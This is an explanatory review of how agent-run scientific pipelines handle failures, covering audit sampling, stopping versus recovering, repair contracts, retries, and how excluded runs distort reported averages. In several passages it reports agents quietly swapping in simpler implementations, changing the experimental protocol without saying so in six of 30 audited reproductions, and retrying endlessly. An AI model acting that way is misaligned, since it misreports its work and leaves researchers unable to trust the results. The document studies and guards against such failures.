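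*Audit-Grade Harness for Agent-driven Scientific Computation Workflows* combines a log of every action with a verifier that starts without the first agent's conversation and can use a different model. Among other problems, it targets "Silent Degradation", in which an agent substitutes a simpler implementation without reporting it. The design is sensible, but the evidence is three case studies, which cannot show how many substitutions the verifier would miss.

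### Spot checks

Even good records need occasional checks against what actually ran. For a sample of runs marked complete, someone can import the code again in the saved container, compare the hashes and repeat a short part of the experiment. If a fraction r of these runs are in fact degraded, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one is:

chance = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 20% of runs are degraded, auditing ten runs at random has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one of them. Lower rates require much larger samples for the same chance of detection.

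| Share of runs degraded | Chance with 10 audits | Chance with 30 audits | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 59 |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | 29 |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% | 14 |

The table assumes that an audit always detects a degraded run. If it detects only half of them, the 89% falls to 65%. Ten clean audits also don't rule out a high rate of degraded runs. If 26% of runs were degraded, a sample of ten would contain none about 5% of the time.

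The sample must be random and should cover all the machines. If four of ten machines have the old container, auditing ten runs from one of the other six will find nothing. One degraded run may be enough to find the rest, because the harness can search its records for every run that used the same container and version of margin_loss.py.

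## When should a pipeline stop, and when may it continue with something simpler?

If the harness tries to import margin_loss.py before training, it can detect the missing package before the run starts. It can then stop, install the package, or train with cross-entropy and label the score as cross-entropy. The last option labels the result accurately but doesn't test the new loss.

### The case for stopping

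A pipeline fails closed if it stops and reports failure when a check does not pass, rather than continuing with a substitute. The main argument for this is that a run without a score cannot mislead anyone about the score. *Spatial Atlas* (Sharma, 2026) describes an agent that partly works this way. The part that writes programs for machine-learning competitions has three attempts, of up to ten minutes each, to produce one that runs. If all three fail, the task fails, unless the operator has separately switched on an option to submit placeholder predictions instead. ARA, by contrast, forwards its last script even if no script has passed its checks.

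Another part of the agent answers questions about distances in photographs. In strict mode, it measures the gap between two objects on a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene. If the reconstruction has too few reliable points, it returns "measurement unavailable" and never falls back to a language model's estimate of where the objects are. Only the benchmark software can use strict mode. Ordinary requests go to a more lenient version, which falls back to the model's estimates by default.

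Failing closed helps only when a check detects the failure. For tabular data, Sharma's agent gives the language model a code template that uses AutoGluon, a package that trains and combines many models. If AutoGluon is not installed, the template switches to LightGBM. The program then succeeds on its first attempt, so the three-attempt limit never applies. Sharma reports no benchmark scores for the agent, so we can't tell how many tasks it fails to complete because of the stricter rules.

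A pipeline should clearly stop when continuing would produce a false finding. *AblateCell* (2026) describes a system that reproduces published models of cells and then runs ablations on them. If the system cannot find the component to remove, it changes nothing and reports that the ablation failed. If it instead ran the unchanged program and recorded the result as an ablation, the component would appear to contribute nothing. Problems in matching a paper's component names to its code caused about half of the system's failures.

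### The case for recovering

The best evidence for recovery is a test by Liu and colleagues. When they switched off AutoResearchClaw's repair loop, the first runtime error ended the run.

| | With repair | Without repair |
|---|---|---|
| Topics with a finished manuscript | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Finished manuscripts that reached the acceptance score | 3 of 10 | 1 of 6 |
| Average quality of finished manuscripts (out of 10) | 5.62 | 4.83 |

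The six topics that finished without repair were disproportionately the easier ones. A pipeline that stops at every error therefore loses difficult experiments first, and its finished papers overrepresent the easier ideas it tried. The benefit of repair may be smaller than four topics, though, because some repairs may have dropped the difficult part of the experiment.

Better planning can prevent some of these failures. AutoResearchClaw finished six topics when it had debates between model instances but no repair loop, and four when it had neither. This is evidence against Liu and colleagues' suggestion that debate without repair leads to ambitious experiments that crash. One debater's job is to reject infeasible plans, which may explain the difference.

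*EffGen* (2026) describes an agent framework that does more to recover from failures. When retries fail, it can try a similar tool, return partial results with a note about what is missing, or replace a team of agents with a single agent. These options are sensible for an assistant looking up recent news. But in an experiment comparing teams with single agents, switching to a single agent would replace the method under test with its baseline.

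### Repair within fixed limits

For ABE-Ralph, *Beyond Execution* proposes allowing repairs that change only settings the experiment's contract leaves open. A repair could not, for example, cut the dataset below a minimum size.

In the paper's example, training runs out of GPU memory. Shrinking the images from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64 could solve this, but it would remove 15/16 of the pixels and result in a different experiment. ABE-Ralph may instead process fewer images at a time (micro-batches) and use gradient accumulation, which combines their results before each model update.

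Suppose each update normally uses a batch of 64 images. The gradient for an image indicates how to adjust the model to reduce its error on that image, and the update uses the average of all 64 gradients. If A₁ to A₄ are the average gradients of four micro-batches of 16 images, then:

average over 64 images = (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄) ÷ 4

The update is the same apart from rounding, but only 16 images need to be in memory at once. The repair works only if the program accumulates the gradients, but the paper's wording would also permit halving the micro-batch without doing so, which would halve the number of images per update and could change the result. Elsewhere, the paper counts an unreported cut in batch size as a silent change of protocol. A contract should therefore fix the number of images per update as well as the image size.

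The agent may break the limits even when they are written down. In six of the 30 reproductions that the developers audited, it still changed the protocol silently. The harness should compare the effective configuration with the contract after every repair, before it starts the full run.

Sometimes no permitted change is enough, and the experiment has to end early. To prepare for this, AutoResearchClaw tells the model to run every condition once before varying other settings. Suppose an experiment has four conditions with five repetitions each, but there is time for only eight runs. Running the conditions one after another would complete the first, start the second and never reach the other two. Running them in rounds would give two repetitions of each, enough for a weak comparison of all four.

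### Harder cases

For some models, gradient accumulation doesn't reproduce the original update. Many image models use batch normalisation, which rescales values using their mean and variance in the current batch. With micro-batches, these statistics come from 16 images instead of 64, so the gradients change. The effect is often small with 16 images but can be serious with two. If the plan allows this change, the baseline should use the same micro-batches, and the report should state their size.

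For SimCLR, the image-learning method in one of the 30 reproductions, the batch size is part of the method. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image and learns to tell a copy's partner from the copies of other images in the batch. With a batch of 64 images, it has to distinguish each partner from 126 other copies, but with a micro-batch of 16 there are only 30. Ordinary gradient accumulation cannot restore the missing comparisons, so a general list of safe repairs would be unreliable, and the contract has to take the method into account.

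Even changing only the random seed between attempts can hide how unstable a method is. Suppose training with the new loss diverges, meaning that the error grows out of control, in half of all runs, while training with cross-entropy diverges in a tenth. If the harness allows three attempts with a new seed each time, 87.5% of the planned runs with the new loss will finish, compared with 99.9% for cross-entropy, which hides most of the difference in stability. The harness should therefore record each divergence as a result of the method. A retry after a lost connection doesn't create this problem because it can keep the original seed.

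Retries can also favour some inputs over others. *Handling Errors*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to errors in its evaluation software Inspect, gives the example of a bug that only certain inputs trigger. Those inputs get more attempts, and so perhaps more chances to succeed. Inspect saves the error behind each retry, and the guide recommends checking whether retried samples have significantly different results from the rest. By default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first error, but users can allow a given number or share of samples to fail.

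The harness should set the retry limit, because agents are poor at recognising permanent faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) found that agents treated every failure as temporary and retried with small variations instead of diagnosing it. One agent continued even after noting that it could stop.

### Failed runs that drop out of the average

*AI Scientists for Building Virtual-Cell Models* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CellForge, a system that designs and trains models to predict how cells respond to drugs and genetic changes. Its coding agent has up to five attempts to get a model working. If it never produces a model that can be trained, Tang and colleagues exclude the run and start another, until they have three completed runs for each dataset. They report the average of those three.

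The paper states this rule openly, and the average is a reasonable measure of how good a CellForge model is once a run has produced one. It doesn't show how often CellForge succeeds or how many resources each success takes. If 60% of runs succeeded, for example, three completed runs would take five attempts on average. The rule could also affect the paper's account of which designs CellForge chooses for each kind of data. Complicated designs are probably harder to get working, so the completed runs may contain simpler models than the agents usually propose.

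An average can also leave out runs even when the stated rule counts failures as zero. On 20 scientific topics, AutoResearchClaw averaged 0.912 in biology (7 topics), 0.898 in statistics (3) and 0.489 in high-energy physics (10). Liu and colleagues report an overall score of 0.867, which they describe as an average over all 20 topics with failed runs counted as zero. But weighting the three averages by the number of topics gives about 0.70. The published score matches an average of seven biology runs, two statistics runs and one physics run, and the overall scores of the two rival systems are also consistent with a total of ten runs. AutoResearchClaw would still be far ahead of both, but its weak physics results barely affect the published score.

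The missing share can be large. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) analyses Terminal-Bench, a test of agents on command-line tasks, and excludes the roughly 27% of trials that ended in infrastructure errors such as sandbox crashes. If an agent lost 27% of its trials this way and passed 60% of the rest, its success rate over all trials could be between 44% and 71%. The 60% is a good estimate only if the lost trials were about as hard as the others, but memory-heavy tasks may be more likely to crash the sandbox.

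### Counting different failures separately

Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, separates failures by what went wrong. An agent has to work out a physical law from simulated data, and some of the laws differ from the textbook version. In one, gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.3 instead of 2.

A scientific failure is a completed answer that is wrong. In a representation failure, the agent gives an answer but the grading program cannot read the equation. In an infrastructure failure, the run ends before the agent gives an answer. Only scientific failures are evidence about the agent's reasoning, though all three affect how reliable the system is in practice. Chauhan published results before the study was complete.

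| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| The law predicted new data accurately enough | 10 |
| The law did not | 10 |
| Representation failure | 2 |
| Infrastructure failure | 1 |
| Not yet run | 37 |

The success rate is 50% among readable answers and 43% among all 23 attempted runs. The counts are separate, so readers can calculate whichever rate they need. Chauhan allows a rerun after an infrastructure failure only if there is no completed answer, so wrong answers are never rerun. When the grading program could not read some valid equations during development, Chauhan fixed the program and applied it again to all the saved answers. ABE-Ralph similarly recovers scores from logs and saved models when a results file is unusable.

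Failures are easy to misclassify. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) at first counted 30 episodes that ended in connection errors as failures by the agent. In another test, the robot's vision service went offline and the agent correctly said so, but the grader marked the answer as a failure. The study now treats every episode with a connection error in the vision service as inconclusive, even if the agent succeeded, and reruns it. Rerunning only the failed episodes would raise the success rate.

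The opposite mistake is to blame the infrastructure for a weak system's failures. Under the rules in *ETA* (2026), an agent that uses up its time, tokens or permitted recoveries in a working environment counts as having failed. The researchers must decide what to exclude before they see any results. If a fault may have affected one run in a matched pair, they must discard both.

A pipeline also can't sort failures by exit code alone. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), a comparison of agent harnesses, found 85 runs that ended normally without producing any of the required files. In 40 of them, the transcript contained no error message.

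If some runs still have no score after a rerun, *AGIBenchmark* (2026) recommends reporting the success rate as a range, from counting them all as failures to counting them all as successes. The range is narrow when few runs are missing. In its additional experiments, *From Evidence to Action* (2026) scored 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs, so the 11 missing runs could change the overall success rate by only about half a percentage point.

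AutoResearchClaw is right to stop before drafting a paper when it has no usable measurements, but it gives the same result whether the cause is a missing package, an unavailable dataset or an overambitious plan. Liu and colleagues propose writing the draft anyway and stating the cause in its header and limitations section. A short failure report could give the same information without being mistaken for a finding.

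### Choosing a response in advance

The table applies these rules to common errors. The harness should record every retry and change. If a change could affect the score, the harness should also apply it to the baseline. A run that uses a declared fallback counts as degraded, and its score stays out of the intended method's average because including it would dilute the measured gain. For the failed loss, the harness would try to install the missing package and stop if it couldn't.

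| Error | Retry | Permitted change | Declared fallback | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost connection or service offline | Yes, with the same seed and a fixed limit | Another server with the same data and model version | A different model, under its own name | At the retry limit; count as an infrastructure failure |
| Missing package | After installing it | Install the version in the lock file | Another method, under its own name | If the package does not exist or cannot be installed |
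| Out of memory | Only after a change | Micro-batches with gradient accumulation, if the method allows them | Smaller images or a smaller model, as a different experiment | If no permitted change fits in memory |
| Time limit reached | Only if the machine was at fault | Continue from a saved state within the total time allowed | Fewer repetitions, reported as incomplete | If some conditions have no results |
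| Pretrained weights missing or corrupted | Yes, then check the file's hash | Get the identical file from another source | Training from scratch, as a different experiment | If the claim depends on those weights |
| Dataset missing | Yes | Get the same version from another source | Another real dataset, under its own name | If the only alternative is made-up data |
| Training diverges | No | Only a remedy in the original plan | None | Record the divergence as a result |
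| Component to be removed not found | Search again, up to a fixed limit | Correct the name or location | None | Report that the ablation did not run |
| Results file unreadable | No | Recover the same scores from the logs | None | If no measurement exists |
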